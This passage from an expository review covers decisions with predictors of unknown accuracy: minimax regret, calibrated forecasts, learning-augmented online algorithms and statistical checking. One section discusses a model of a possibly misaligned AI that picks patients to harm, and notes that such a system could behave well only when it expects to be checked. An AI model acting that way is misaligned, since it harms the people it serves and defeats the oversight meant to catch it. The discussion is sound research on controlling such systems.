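In the urn, belief starts at exactly 1/2 and ends as a range, but the effect can be more extreme. Suppose a yes-or-no question has even odds, and a predictor answers it with an accuracy somewhere between 40% and 80%, the same for both answers. The probability of yes is then between 40% and 80% after a "yes", and between 20% and 60% after a "no". Both ranges contain the original 50%, so either answer leaves the decision maker with a vaguer belief, which statisticians call dilation. With even odds, dilation happens whenever the predictor could be either better or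 worse than a coin toss.

Bayesians object that free information should never make anybody worse off, since they could always ignore it. Consider a bet that wins 10 if the true answer is yes and loses 9 if it is no. At a 50% chance of yes, the bet is worth +0.5. The worst-case reasoner values it at 0.4 × 10 − 0.6 × 9 = −1.4 after a prediction of "yes" and at 0.2 × 10 − 0.8 × 9 = −5.2 after a "no". She knows beforehand that she will decline the bet either way, so she would pay up to 0.5 not to hear the prediction. A Bayesian who expects the prediction to be 60% accurate takes the bet after a "yes", when it is worth +2.4, and declines it after a "no". This is worth 1.2 on average, 0.7 more than betting without the prediction.

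The worst-case reasoner can avoid paying to remain ignorant if she commits to a plan before the answer arrives. Always taking the bet is worth +0.5 however accurate the prediction is, while taking it only after a "yes" could be worth as little as −0.7, so she commits to always taking it. This removes the inconsistency, but she ignores the prediction, just as the maximin firm ignored its evidence.

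### A game against Nature

Minimax regret gives the decision maker a reason to use the data, because ignoring a good source also causes regret. In *Learning Against Nature*, Che, Li and Luo (2026) combine minimax regret with commitment, meaning that the decision maker chooses her rule for forming beliefs before any signal arrives. She starts with even odds on two states and expects n independent signals. Each signal points to the true state with the same unknown probability π, called the precision, which lies between 1/2 and 1. Her rule assigns a belief to every possible count of signals pointing to each state. Her regret is the average squared difference between her belief and that of an oracle who sees the same signals and knows π. An imaginary opponent called Nature picks π to make this regret as large as possible.

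The squared difference suits a belief that has to be used for many purposes, because using it is equivalent to assuming a later yes-or-no decision whose break-even threshold is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1.

Committing to a decision rule before seeing the data matters here too. If the decision maker instead minimized regret separately for each count, the worst-case precision could vary with the count, and the largest regret would not fall however many signals she collected.

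With one signal, the oracle's belief in the state the signal indicates equals the signal's precision, π. The decision maker's belief a is furthest from the oracle's at π = 1/2 or π = 1, and the largest gap is smallest when these two are equal, at a = 3/4. So a single "yes" from a source of unknown precision justifies a belief of 75%. With two signals, the same method gives a belief of about 79% if they agree and 50% if they don't, and the largest regret falls from 0.063 to 0.043.

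With three or more signals, Nature no longer uses π = 1. A perfect source always gives unanimous signals, so the decision maker could react strongly to unanimity and cautiously to everything else. Nature does better by mixing worthless signals with slightly informative ones, and it makes the informative ones weaker as the number of signals grows.

#### Why the rate is 1/√n

The number of correct signals exceeds n/2 by n(π − 1/2) on average, with a standard deviation of about √n/2. If π stays a fixed distance above 1/2, this excess becomes much larger than the standard deviation as n grows, so the decision maker and the oracle can both infer the state from the count, and regret disappears. If π − 1/2 shrinks faster than 1/√n, the excess becomes negligible relative to the standard deviation. Even the oracle then learns nothing, both stay at 50%, and regret disappears again. The ratio of the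 excess to the standard deviation settles at a fixed value, 2c, only when π = 1/2 + c/√n, and the oracle then still learns something that the decision maker cannot safely conclude.

Che and colleagues find that when there are very many signals, Nature makes them worthless with probability 0.524 and otherwise sets c to about 0.799. In the second case, each signal's precision is about 58% if there are 100 signals and 50.8% if there are 10,000. They prove that the 1/√n rate also holds for any finite set of signals and for any strictly proper scoring rule, which is a way of grading reported beliefs that gives the best expected score only to an honest report.

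Learning therefore stays incomplete. These values give a regret of about 0.033 in the limit. In the worst case, the typical (root-mean-square) gap between the two beliefs is 25 percentage points with one signal, 21 with two, and still 18 with unlimited data.

#### The recommended belief and its cost

For large n, the rule depends on how far the count k of signals for a state lies from half, measured in standard deviations: z = (k − n/2)/(√n/2). The belief in that state is

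(1 − w + wA) / (2(1 − w) + w(A + B)),

with A = exp(2cz − 2c²), B = exp(−2cz − 2c²), w = 0.476 and c = 0.799. This is Bayes' rule for somebody who thinks there is a 52% chance that the signals are worthless and a 48% chance that they are barely informative. Applied to 100 signals, it gives the following beliefs.

| Signals for the state | Robust belief | Belief if precision is known to be 60% |
|---|---|---|
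| 55 | 68% | 98% |
| 60 | 88% | 99.97% |
| 65 | 97% | over 99.99% |
| 70 | 99% | over 99.99% |

If the source is good, this caution delays action. For a decision that requires 90% certainty, someone who knows the precision is 60% needs 53 of 100 signals in favor, while the robust decision maker needs 61.

With a fixed precision above 1/2, her belief converges to the truth, but her squared error falls like e^(−C√n), where C = 4c(2π − 1), while the oracle's falls at least as fast as an exponential in n. To reduce a small error to its square, the oracle needs about twice as much data and she needs about four times as much. Her belief is almost always too weak after many signals, but it can be too strong after a few. For example, 75% after one signal is too high if the precision is 55%.

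These numbers depend on the signals being independent. Asking one AI system the same question a hundred times does not provide a hundred independent signals, because a system that misreads a case once is likely to misread it again. In the model, the decision maker also gets no feedback, so she has to infer the source's quality entirely from how much its signals agree. She could learn more from a few checked answers.

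### Forecasts that are only partly calibrated

A predictor sometimes comes with a partial guarantee, which is weaker than full calibration but more than Che and colleagues' decision maker has. Full calibration is feasible for a single yes-or-no outcome, but when a forecast gives probabilities for many outcomes at once, the data needed grow exponentially with the number of outcomes.

Kiyani, Hassani and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Decision Making with Partially Calibrated Forecasts*, study weaker guarantees of the form

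E[h(f) × (y − f)] = 0 for every h in H,

where f is the forecast, y is the outcome and H is a list of test functions. Each function gives weights to the forecasts, and the errors must cancel out under those weights. If h is 1 for every forecast, the forecasts only have to be right on average overall. If h is 1 for forecasts above 90% and 0 for the rest, they have to be right on average within that group. When H contains every function, the guarantee amounts to full calibration.

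The decision maker considers every pattern of true probabilities that fits the guarantee and picks the rule with the highest expected gain in the worst case. The invoice firm gains an average of 100q − 90 minutes by following a reading that is right with probability q. Suppose the predictor marks half its readings 95% and the other half 85%, and the only guarantee is that 90% are right overall. A firm that trusts the marks follows the first half and expects to gain 5 minutes on each. But the guarantee also allows the first half to be right 80% of the time and the second half 100%, in which case the firm loses an average of 10 minutes on each reading it follows. The worst-case rule treats both halves alike, for instance by ignoring every reading, for a gain of zero.

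Larger problems need a computer. Kiyani and colleagues use duality, a standard method in optimization. A convex program assigns a number λ to each test function, and the decision maker can then take each forecast v separately and choose the action a with the highest value of

min over y of [u(a, y) + Σ λ h(v)(y − v)].

Without the sum, this would be the safest action for someone with no forecast. The sum offsets part of the damage from imagined truths y that differ from v, because the guarantee requires these differences to cancel out across forecasts.

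#### When trusting the forecast is already best

A user needs none of this calculation if the predictor is guaranteed to meet a modest condition called decision calibration, which requires its forecasts to be right on average within each group of cases where they lead that user to the same action. Kiyani and colleagues prove that, under this condition, no strategy does better in the worst case than acting as if the forecasts were true.

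Suppose the firm follows equal numbers of readings marked 98% and 92%. Decision calibration guarantees that 95% of them are right. Those marked 98% might really be right 90% of the time and those marked 92% always right, but the firm still gains 5 minutes per followed reading on average. If it started following only the readings marked 98%, it might gain nothing.

Payoffs are linear in the probabilities, so under decision calibration the average payoff from trusting the forecasts is the same whatever the true probabilities are, as long as they fit the guarantee. The guarantee allows for every forecast being exactly right, in which case no other rule has a higher average payoff. So no other rule has a better worst case than trusting the forecasts, and this remains true under stronger guarantees.

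A maker can decision-calibrate one predictor for several users, but the guarantee depends on what each user has at stake. If the firm's clerk learns to type faster, and this raises the firm's threshold for following a reading from 90% to 95%, the firm stops following readings marked 92%, and the old guarantee does not cover the readings it still follows.

Some predictors satisfy a weaker condition automatically. When a regression model with a linear final layer minimizes squared error, its errors are uncorrelated with its predictions. Kiyani and colleagues derived the worst-case rule for this condition and tested it with a small neural network on two datasets. The rule did better than trusting the forecasts when the data shifted in ways that preserved the condition, and only slightly worse when the data did not shift. Its guarantee no longer holds if a shift breaks the condition.

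### An AI that may be opposed

Che and colleagues rule out signals that systematically mislead. Fudenberg and Liang, in *Friend or Foe* (2026, latest version June), consider an AI system that may be working against its user. A designer must decide which patients receive a treatment that is worth +1 to those it helps and −1 to those it harms. She knows only the share p of each group that it would help. The AI has additional information about individuals and picks the patients. It is either aligned, and maximizes her payoff, or misaligned, and minimizes it. She doesn't know which it is, or how the additional information relates to treatment success.

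The designer can fix the share of each group that gets treated, which is easy to audit. She can also restrict the AI's inputs so that the probability of success, given those inputs, stays within known bounds for every patient. Each policy has a best-case payoff, with an aligned AI and useful information, and a worst-case payoff, with a misaligned AI and information that helps it do the most harm. The frontier consists of the policies where raising one payoff means lowering the other. The designer chooses among them by giving the worst case a weight η and the best case 1 − η.

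#### Why the slope is −1

In a group where the treatment would help 4/9 of the patients, the designer without the AI treats nobody and gets 0. If she lets an AI with unrestricted inputs choose 4/9 of the group to treat, she gets 4/9 if the AI is aligned, because it picks exactly the patients who would benefit, and −4/9 if it is misaligned, because it picks only patients who wouldn't. Treating a smaller share reduces the gain and the loss equally.

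The same happens in a group where the treatment helps 70%. Treating everyone earns 0.4. Letting the AI choose 70% of the group to treat earns 0.7 at best and 0.1 at worst, which is 0.3 more or less than treating everyone. Because the possible gain and loss are equal, a designer who gives the worst case more than half the weight should not use the AI. Limiting the treatment rate reduces how much she can lose but doesn't improve the ratio of gain to loss. She still needs the limit, because without it a misaligned AI could treat everyone in the first group who doesn't benefit, which is 5/9 of that group.

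#### How known bounds help

Now suppose the designer restricts the inputs so that no patient in the first group can appear to have less than a 1/3 chance of success, and has the AI treat 1/6 of the group. An aligned AI can still find patients who are certain to benefit, and earns 1/6. A misaligned AI at worst chooses patients with a 1/3 chance, which earns 1/6 × (1/3 − 2/3) = −1/18. The gain in the best case is now three times the loss in the worst case. With η = 5/8, this policy is worth 1/36, compared with −1/9 for full delegation and 0 for no delegation.

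Fudenberg and Liang prove that the best restriction is one-sided. In a group that the treatment is unlikely to help, the inputs may identify sure successes but should not identify sure failures. If p is below 1/2, the best lower bound is

1 − √((1 − p)/(2η))

for intermediate values of η, and this formula gives the 1/3 in the example. A designer with a low η sets no bound, and one with η above 1/(2(1 − p)) does without the AI. If p is above 1/2, the restriction is reversed.

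With the best bounds, the designer stops using the AI for the first group only when η reaches 0.90, instead of 0.50. For groups where the treatment helps 70% and 10% of members, the cutoffs are about 0.71 and 0.56. She should therefore rely on the AI first in groups where p is close to 1/2, because her own information is least decisive there.

These gains depend on knowing the bounds. A designer who doesn't know how the inputs relate to treatment success may have trouble showing that no combination of them identifies a patient whose chance of success is below 1/3. Fudenberg and Liang assume she can choose the bounds, and leave open how to derive them from real data.

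#### Opposed is worse than random

An AI that hallucinates picks patients without regard to need. If it chose 4/9 of the first group this way, the designer would earn 4/9 × (4/9 − 5/9) = −4/81, or about −0.05. That is one-ninth of the loss from an opposed AI with unrestricted inputs. If the AI otherwise targeted perfectly, she could tolerate a hallucination probability of up to 90%. This matches the 0.90 cutoff above because, near that cutoff, the inputs contain so little information about who would be harmed that an opposed AI can hardly do worse than choose at random.

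With an ordinary predictor, more information improves decisions unless it causes problems such as overfitting, but an opposed AI can use that information to find the patients it would harm most. The opposed AI's record may also be misleading, because a system that conceals its aims could choose well whenever it expects someone to check. An error rate estimated from checked cases would then be too low for unchecked cases.

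Few systems are likely to be either perfectly aligned or perfectly opposed, and Fudenberg and Liang leave the cases in between for later work. *A Decision-Theoretic Approach for Managing Misalignment* (2025) addresses some of these cases. It proves that handing every decision to an AI is rational only if its values almost perfectly match the user's. With moderate misalignment, delegating particular kinds of problem can still be rational if the AI is sufficiently more accurate than the user or can do enough that the user cannot.

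## Theory of many decisions: guarantees that hold at any error rate

The invoice firm can treat each reading separately, because following one doesn't limit what it can do with the next. Many other decisions affect later ones. A firm that buys a machine today still has it tomorrow, and an advertising slot sold to one customer can't be sold to another. An online algorithm makes such decisions as they come up, without seeing what comes later. An algorithm with predictions also receives advice about the future. Its designer doesn't know how accurate the advice will be, and wants the algorithm to do well if the advice is right and avoid disaster if it is wrong.

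The usual measure is the competitive ratio, which compares the algorithm's cost with that of the best plan possible with full knowledge of the future. An algorithm with a ratio of 2 never costs more than twice as much as that plan. Consistency and robustness are both competitive ratios. A designer can prove both without knowing the error rate, because neither depends on it.

### Rent or buy

Suppose the invoice firm needs a scanner for an unknown number of days. Renting costs $1 a day and buying costs $100. If the firm knew the future, it would buy at once if it needed the scanner for 100 days or more, and rent otherwise. Without a forecast, its best fixed rule is to rent for 99 days and buy on day 100. It then pays at most $199 when $100 would have been enough, a ratio of just under 2.

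Now a predictor forecasts the number of days. If the firm simply believes it, the ratio is 1 when the forecast is right. But if the forecast is 30 days and the firm needs the scanner for 3,000, it pays $3,000 instead of $100. Kumar, Purohit and Svitkina (2024), in *Improving Online Algorithms via ML Predictions*, a corrected version of a 2018 paper, limit the damage with a trust parameter λ between 0 and 1. With b as the purchase price, the rule is:

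- If the forecast is at least b days, buy on day λb.
- If the forecast is shorter, buy on day b/λ.

A smaller λ means more trust. When the forecast is long, the firm rents for about λb days, then buys, paying about (1 + λ)b in total. If the forecast is right, the best plan costs b, so the ratio is 1 + λ. If it is wrong, the worst case is that the firm stops needing the scanner just after buying it. The best plan would then have cost λb, so the ratio is (1 + λ)/λ, or 1 + 1/λ. When the forecast is short and right, the firm never buys and pays the lowest possible cost. If a short forecast is wrong, the firm may pay b/λ in rent and then b to buy when b would have been enough, which again gives 1 + 1/λ. The rule therefore has a consistency of 1 + λ and a robustness of 1 + 1/λ.

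| Case (b = $100) | λ = 1: buy on day 100 | λ = 0.5: buy on day 50 or 200 |
|---|---|---|
| Long forecast, right | $199 against $100 (1.99) | $149 against $100 (1.49) |
| Long forecast, need ends on the day of purchase | $199 against $100 (1.99) | $149 against $50 (2.98) |
| Short forecast, right | No excess cost | No excess cost |
| Short forecast, need continues past the purchase | $199 against $100 (1.99) | $299 against $100 (2.99) |

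With λ = 1, the firm ignores the forecast. With λ = 0.5, it does better if the forecast is right and worse if it is wrong. If a fraction γ of forecasts is wrong in the most expensive way, the average ratio is at most

(1 − γ)(1 + λ) + γ(1 + 1/λ).

For λ = 0.5 this comes to 1.5 + 1.5γ, which is below 2 when γ is below 1/3. In general, the guarantee for a given λ is better than the one for ignoring the forecast if γ is below λ/(1 + λ).

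*Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, a survey by Zhao, Tang and colleagues (2026), reports that no deterministic rule can improve on this trade-off when the purchase price b is high. A firm that picks its purchase day at random can do better on average. Kumar and colleagues prove that when λ = 0.5 and b is high, picking the day with suitable probabilities gives a consistency of about 1.27 and a robustness of about 2.54, compared with 1.5 and 3 for the deterministic rule.

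#### Forecasts that are nearly right

Consistency and robustness describe only the two extremes, and most forecasts are slightly off. Under the λ rule, small errors add little to the cost. If the forecast is 95 days and the truth is 105, the firm with λ = 0.5 is still renting and pays $105, when the lowest possible cost was $100.

Some rules with an equally good trade-off are much more fragile. In *On Tradeoffs in Learning-Augmented Algorithms*, Benomar and Perchet (2025) consider a searcher who looks for a target on a long road without knowing its direction or distance. One optimal rule, with a consistency of 2 and a robustness of 10, has her turn around exactly at the predicted point. If the target is an inch farther on, she walks back past the start and far down the other side before she returns, and the ratio jumps from 2 to nearly 10. The seller who charged exactly the predicted value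 had the same problem with measurement noise. The fix is similar too, as the searcher walks past the predicted point by a random distance. With an average overshoot of 50%, the consistency worsens to 2.5, but a prediction that is 1% short now gives an average ratio of at most 2.82.

### When each prediction fails at random

A rent-or-buy forecast is used once, but in other problems advice arrives with every request. The guarantee can then depend on the error rate even though the algorithm doesn't use it. *Augmenting Online Algorithms with ε-Accurate Predictions* (Gupta, Panigrahi and colleagues, 2022) assumes that each prediction is correct with probability at least ε, independently of the past, and can be anything otherwise. So ε is a lower limit on 1 − γ.

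One of their problems is online set cover. Suppose a firm's tasks arrive one at a time, each task needs a software package that can handle it, and a package once bought handles all its later tasks too. For each new task that no owned package can handle, the predictor suggests a package. A correct suggestion belongs to the cheapest collection that would handle every task, including future ones. The algorithm works as follows:

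1. Find the cheapest package that can handle the new task, with price g.
2. If the suggested package costs s, buy it with probability g/s.
3. Otherwise buy the cheapest one.

If the cheapest package costs $20 and the suggested one costs $100, the firm buys the suggested one with probability 1/5 and the cheapest one otherwise. It spends $36 on average, of which $20 goes to the suggested package. In general, if the cheapest package costs g, the firm spends at most 2g on average, of which g goes to the suggested package. The suggestion belongs to the best collection with probability at least ε, so on average at least εg goes to packages from that collection. The firm buys each package only once, so it cannot spend more on these packages than the collection's total price. Its total spending is therefore on average at most 2/ε times the best possible cost, which is 2.9 times at an error rate of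 30% and 20 times at 90%.

The firm can follow these steps without knowing ε, though it needs ε to work out what they guarantee. It doesn't need a trust parameter either, because the prices determine how often it follows a suggestion. Gupta and colleagues also prove that no algorithm for this problem can improve on 2/ε by more than a constant factor. If ε might be close to zero, the firm can combine the algorithm with one that uses no predictions and come within a constant factor of the better of their two guarantees.

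For some problems, knowing ε helps. A computer's cache, its fast memory, holds a limited number of pages. Loading a new page means removing an old one, ideally the one that won't be needed for the longest time. An algorithm that always removes the page the predictor names doesn't use ε, and its ratio grows in proportion to 1/ε. Gupta and colleagues' better algorithm waits until the predictor has named a page twice, and its ratio grows only like log(1/ε). It relies on wrong predictions naming pages more or less at random, so that two predictions of the same wrong page are rare. It also uses ε to decide how long to collect predictions. If ε is unknown, the algorithm starts with a guess and squares it, for instance from 1/2 to 1/4 to 1/16, whenever the results are worse than the guess implies.

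#### Unreliable guidance

*Online Algorithms with Unreliable Guidance* (Dallot, Emek and colleagues, 2026) studies a predictor that recommends an action for each request. With probability 1 − β, the guidance is good, meaning that it comes from somebody who knows all the requests and wants to help. With probability β, an adversary who also knows all the requests chooses it. So β is the error rate γ, except that the errors are the most damaging ones instead of random ones.

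Dallot and colleagues propose a "drop or trust blindly" compiler, which turns nearly any ordinary online algorithm into one that uses guidance. For each request, the compiler finds the answers that the ordinary algorithm might give. If the guidance is one of them, the compiler follows it with probability τ. In all other cases it uses the ordinary algorithm's answer. The invoice firm's lottery, which followed a reading with probability p, had the same form. A larger τ means more trust, which is the reverse of λ.

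The guarantee is easiest to see in online matching. Visitors arrive at a website one at a time, each is interested in some of the advertisers, and each advertiser wants one visitor. The ordinary algorithm puts the advertisers in a random order at the start and gives each visitor the first suitable advertiser who is still free. On average it achieves at least 1 − 1/e, or 63%, of the largest possible number of matches. With the compiler, the guaranteed share is the larger of 1/2 and

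(1 − βτ)(1 − e^(−(1−τ)))/(1 − τ).

| Trust τ | All guidance good (consistency) | 30% bad | 50% bad | All guidance bad (robustness) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 63% | 63% | 63% | 63% |
| 0.2 | 69% | 65% | 62% | 55% |
| 0.5 | 79% | 67% | 59% | 50% |
| 0.9 | 95% | 69% | 52% | 50% |

Unlike the earlier ratios, these shares are better when they are higher. A τ of 0.2 gains about 6 percentage points when all the guidance is good and loses 8 when it is all bad. A τ of 0.5 gains about 15 and loses 13. The guarantee never falls below 50%, because any procedure that matches every visitor it can will reach at least half the maximum. The guarantee reaches this floor at a τ of about 0.31. Above that, raising τ improves consistency without lowering robustness, so the only reason to choose 0.5 over 0.9 is the guarantee at error rates between the two extremes of all good and all bad guidance.

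For a cache of 100 pages, the ordinary algorithm has a guaranteed competitive ratio of about 10.4. Setting τ = 0.5 improves this to 4 if all the guidance is good and worsens it to about 20.7 if all the guidance is bad.

### Should the decision maker sample the predictions?

A firm that doesn't know β could check some of the guidance, estimate the error rate and set τ accordingly. Dallot and colleagues argue against building such probing into the algorithm because it works only if the predictor's failure rate stays constant.

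They instead offer a guarantee that holds over every time interval. It compares the algorithm's performance on any stretch of requests with the best anyone could have done from the start of that stretch, given the earlier decisions. If the predictor is good in the morning and bad in the afternoon, the formula applies to each half with its own β, so the two are not averaged together. The guarantee allows for a fixed extra loss, equal to two full caches of page loads in the caching problem, so it means little for very short stretches. Dallot and colleagues conclude that the algorithm gains nothing by probing, since tuning it to one value of β would only weaken the guarantee at others.

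That conclusion is too strong if the error rate is stable. Suppose β is 5% throughout and the website has feedback on 1,000 pieces of guidance. Its estimate of β will usually be within 1.4 percentage points. Raising τ from 0.2 to 0.9 then increases the guaranteed share of matches from 68% to 91%. The τ that maximizes the formula is almost all-or-nothing, with full trust if β is below 1/3 and none if it is above about 42%. A rough estimate of β is therefore enough for most purposes, and refusing to make one can substantially lower the guaranteed share of matches.

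If β then jumps to 50%, the website with τ = 0.9 has a guarantee of 52%, compared with 62% if it had kept τ at 0.2. Raising τ therefore gains 23 points while β stays at 5% and loses about 10 after the jump. By this measure, probing is worthwhile unless β is at 50% for more than about 70% of the remaining requests. A firm that keeps checking could also lower τ again.

A more serious obstacle is that the website may not get the feedback it needs. Nobody can judge the guidance immediately, because the right advertiser for a visitor depends on who arrives later. Gupta and colleagues face this difficulty even when ε is constant, since they get no clear signal that their guess is too high and have to infer it from their algorithm's poor results.

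Dallot and colleagues accept that a third party may monitor the predictor and change τ when its accuracy changes. The interval guarantee then shows what each setting of τ would achieve from that moment on. So the disagreement is mostly about where the probing belongs. Their model assumes that failures are independent, and a predictor that misreads every invoice from one supplier would violate that assumption.

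### Trust that varies by case

A single trust parameter treats all predictions alike, although many predictors report how confident they are in each one. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Online Algorithms with Uncertainty-Quantified Predictions*, study predictions that come with a number δ, an upper limit on the probability that this particular prediction is wrong. For the rent-or-buy problem, they replace γ with δ in the formula for the average ratio and choose the λ that minimizes it. The result is λ = √(δ/(1 − δ)), or 1 if δ is above 50%, and for δ up to 50% the expected ratio is at most

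1 + 2√(δ(1 − δ)).

If a long forecast has a δ of 2%, then λ is 1/7, the firm buys on day 15, and the expected ratio is at most 1.28. If δ is 30%, then λ is about 0.65, the firm buys on day 66, and the expected ratio is at most 1.92.

If the predictor reports an error rate of 2% when the true rate is 30%, the firm buys on day 15, and its expected ratio can be as high as 0.7 × 8/7 + 0.3 × 8 = 3.2, much worse than the 2 it could have had by ignoring the forecast. With λ = 1/7, the rule's guarantee is better than the one from ignoring the forecast only if the true error rate is below 12.5%. The opposite mistake, reporting 30% when the true rate is 2%, does less harm, raising the limit on the expected ratio from 1.28 to 1.67. In both cases the λ rule's robustness holds even though δ is wrong, so the firm never pays more than eight times the best cost in the first case.

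For short forecasts, Sun and colleagues improve the rule by buying on day b instead of waiting until day b/λ. This reduces the ratio after a wrong forecast to 2, so the expected ratio is at most 1 + δ. But they count a forecast as right only if it is exact. If the forecast is 95 days and the actual number is 105, a firm that buys on day 100 pays $199, while a firm that waits pays $105. Waiting is therefore the better protection against measurement noise, although buying on day 100 protects better against hallucination.

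#### Calibrated confidence

Shen, Vitercik and Wikum (2025), in *Algorithms with Calibrated Machine Learning Predictions*, use a predictor that reports a probability v that the firm will need the scanner for more than b days. If the predictor is perfectly calibrated, their rule uses v only when it is above 80%. In that case, the firm rents for b√((1 − v)/v) days before buying, which is 33 days at v = 90% and 14 at v = 98%. The expected ratio is never above 1.8, and no deterministic rule can guarantee a lower ratio for every calibrated predictor.

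Real predictors are only roughly calibrated, so Shen and colleagues include α, the largest gap between a stated probability and the true frequency. For high v, the renting period becomes

b√((1 − v + α)/(v + α)).

Suppose forecasts marked 98% are right only 70% of the time. If the firm sets α to zero, it buys after 14 days and the expected ratio can again reach 3.2. If it sets α to the correct value, 0.28, it rents for 49 days and the ratio stays below 2. An α above zero also limits how much the firm can overpay in any single case, whereas an α of zero sets no limit. The firm never pays more than about 5.6 times the best cost at α = 0.05, or more than twice the best cost at α = 1/3 or higher. A cautious firm can set α higher than it believes necessary, which makes α another trust parameter.

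### Who chooses the trust parameter?

The main objection to these methods is that they seem to replace one unknown number with another. A firm that doesn't know γ must choose λ or τ instead, and Sun and colleagues note that this choice is usually "left to end users". Zhao and colleagues add that λ has to be set before anyone knows the error. Adjusting λ along the way requires some observable sign of the predictor's quality and a separate proof that the guarantees still hold.

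The objection is partly right, because every choice of λ implies a view about the error rate. Under Sun and colleagues' formula, λ = 0.5 is the best choice for somebody who puts γ at 20%, and λ = 1/7 is best for somebody who puts it at 2%. A smaller λ assumes a lower error rate, so a firm that picks 1/7 because a small number sounds cautious is making the less cautious choice.

But choosing λ is easier than estimating γ, for two reasons. First, a wrong λ makes the guarantee worse but doesn't invalidate it, whereas a Bayesian who assumes the wrong error rate could lose as much as the stakes allow. Second, the firm can choose λ using only its own finances. If it could not survive paying more than three times the best possible cost, it needs 1 + 1/λ to be at most 3, so λ must be at least 0.5.

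The firm can also choose λ by minimax regret. If it knows only that γ is between 2% and 30%, it can pick the λ that minimizes the largest possible regret, which is the gap between its guaranteed ratio and the one it could have had if it knew γ. Regret is again largest at one of the two ends of the range, and setting the regrets there equal gives λ of about 0.38. The gap is then at most 0.14 across the range, whereas it could reach 1.28 with λ = 1/7 and 0.72 with λ = 1. If the firm knows nothing about γ, the same method gives λ of about 0.62 and a largest gap of 0.62.

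Some algorithms, like the set-cover rule, have no trust parameter. Cui and Dinitz (2026) give another in *Ski Rental with Distributional Predictions of Unknown Quality*, for the rent-or-buy problem when the forecast is a probability distribution over the number of days. The firm finds the best day to buy if the forecast is right, then waits another √b days, which is 10 days when the price b is $100. If the forecast gives a chance of at most 1/√b that the need will last beyond some earlier day, the firm waits √b days from that earlier day instead. Compared with the best plan for the true distribution, the extra cost is of order √b if the forecast is right and at most of order b log b however wrong it is.

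Cui and Dinitz prove that no algorithm with the first guarantee can have a better second one. Their rule removes the parameter by fixing the trade-off in advance. That trade-off favors trusting the forecast, since b log b is more than the firm would risk by buying on the first day. For firms that want more protection, Cui and Dinitz bring back a parameter λ between 0 and 1. *Robust and Consistent Ski Rental with Distributional Advice* (2026) also keeps the parameter, and limits the expected ratio to 1 + 1/λ − 1/b whatever the forecast error. At λ = 0.5 and a price of $100, that limit is 2.99, the same as the worst case for a single forecast.

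## Statistics: estimating the error rate from checked and unchecked outputs

Rules that work at any error rate perform somewhat worse than rules a firm could use if it knew its own rate. A firm can learn its rate directly by checking a random sample of outputs against the truth. At first, the invoice firm can do this with little extra work, because the clerk is still typing every amount and somebody only has to compare the typed amounts with the AI's readings.

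### Checking a random sample

If the error rate is γ, then n readings in a row are all right with probability (1 − γ)^n. After n clean checks, the 95% upper bound is the rate at which this probability is exactly 5%:

1 − 0.05^(1/n).

For 29 clean checks, the bound is 9.8%, just under the firm's break-even threshold of 10%. The rule of three approximates the bound as 3/n for n clean checks, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. For 29 checks it gives 10.3%, which is slightly too high.

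This test often rejects good predictors. One with a 2% error rate has about a 56% chance of making no mistakes in 29 checks (0.98^29), so the firm would reject it about 44% of the time. The firm can tolerate a few errors if it checks more readings.

| Errors allowed | Checks needed for a bound below 10% | Chance that a predictor with a 2% rate passes |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 29 | 56% |
| 1 | 46 | 77% |
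| 2 | 61 | 88% |
| 3 | 76 | 93% |

The firm has to pick a row before it starts checking.

Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) point out in *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing* that the 95% means a predictor with an error rate above the bound would pass the test at most 5% of the time. People often misread it as the probability that the predictor being tested has a rate below the bound. Suppose 99 of every 100 predictors on the market have an error rate of 12% and the other has 2%. About four in five of those that pass 29 checks would have the 12% rate.

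The bound also covers only cases like those in the sample, so 29 invoices from one supplier reveal little about the others.

### Adding what the firm already believes

A Bayesian firm can use the checks to update a probability distribution for the error rate, usually a Beta distribution, whose two parameters work like counts of errors and correct readings. Beta(1, 1) is the uniform prior, which treats every rate from 0 to 100% as equally likely. After r errors and k correct readings, the distribution becomes Beta(1 + r, 1 + k), with a mean of (1 + r)/(2 + r + k). Only the mean matters for a single invoice, and it drops below 10% after 9 checks with no errors.

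The uniform prior gives a 90% probability to error rates above 10%, even though it looks neutral. Few firms could defend that prior, or any other complete prior. Conservative Bayesian inference requires the assessor to state only a partial belief, such as "I am 50% confident that the rate is at most 2%". The assessor then reports the least favorable conclusion from all the priors that fit this statement.

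Zhao and colleagues prove that, for a claim about an upper bound, the worst prior has just two points. If θ is the firm's confidence in a rate of at most 2%, the worst prior for clean checks puts θ on exactly 2% and the rest just above 10%. By Bayes' rule, the firm reaches 95% confidence in a rate of 10% or less once

θ × 0.98^n ≥ 19 × (1 − θ) × 0.90^n,

where 19 is the ratio of 95% to 5%. With θ = 50% this takes 35 clean checks. The number is different if the firm only wants the mean error rate to be below 10%.

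| Belief before checking | Clean checks until the mean is below 10% | Clean checks until a rate of 10% or less is 95% probable |
|---|---|---|
| Even odds on 2% and 30% | 3 | 9 |
| Uniform prior | 9 | 28 |
| 50% confident of at most 2%, otherwise worst case | 3 | 35 |
| 10% confident of at most 2%, otherwise worst case | 13 | 61 |

The two right-hand columns differ so much because a different prior is worst for each. A rate just above 10% is the hardest to rule out, but it does the firm almost no harm. The rate that raises the mean most is high enough to do harm but low enough to have survived the checks. After three clean checks, it is about 32%. Zhao and colleagues warn against reusing the worst prior from one question for another, because doing so always makes the result too optimistic. For example, a firm that split its belief evenly between 2% and just above 10% would calculate a mean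 of about 6% and follow the predictor without checking anything.

Three checks that find no errors are enough to justify following the next reading, but not a large batch of readings, because under the worst-case prior there is still a one-in-four chance that the error rate is about 32%.

### Rare errors

The number of checks needed is inversely proportional to the error rate the firm wants to rule out. An upper bound of 1% takes 299 checks with no errors, a bound of 0.1% takes 2,995, and a bound of one in a million takes about 3 million.

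For deaths caused by self-driving cars, the amount of driving required becomes impractical. Zhao and colleagues start from the American figure for human drivers in 2013, 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By the classical method, a maker needs 275 million miles without a death to show with 95% confidence that its cars are no worse. With conservative Bayesian inference, the maker needs only 69 million if the assessor is already 90% confident that the cars are a hundred times safer than human drivers, but 476 million if the assessor is 10% confident. The required mileage therefore depends heavily on the prior belief, which needs evidence of its own, such as a separately verified safety system that can stop the car. If that belief concerns only a rate a hundred times better than human drivers, no number of miles without a death can support a claim that the cars are safer than that.

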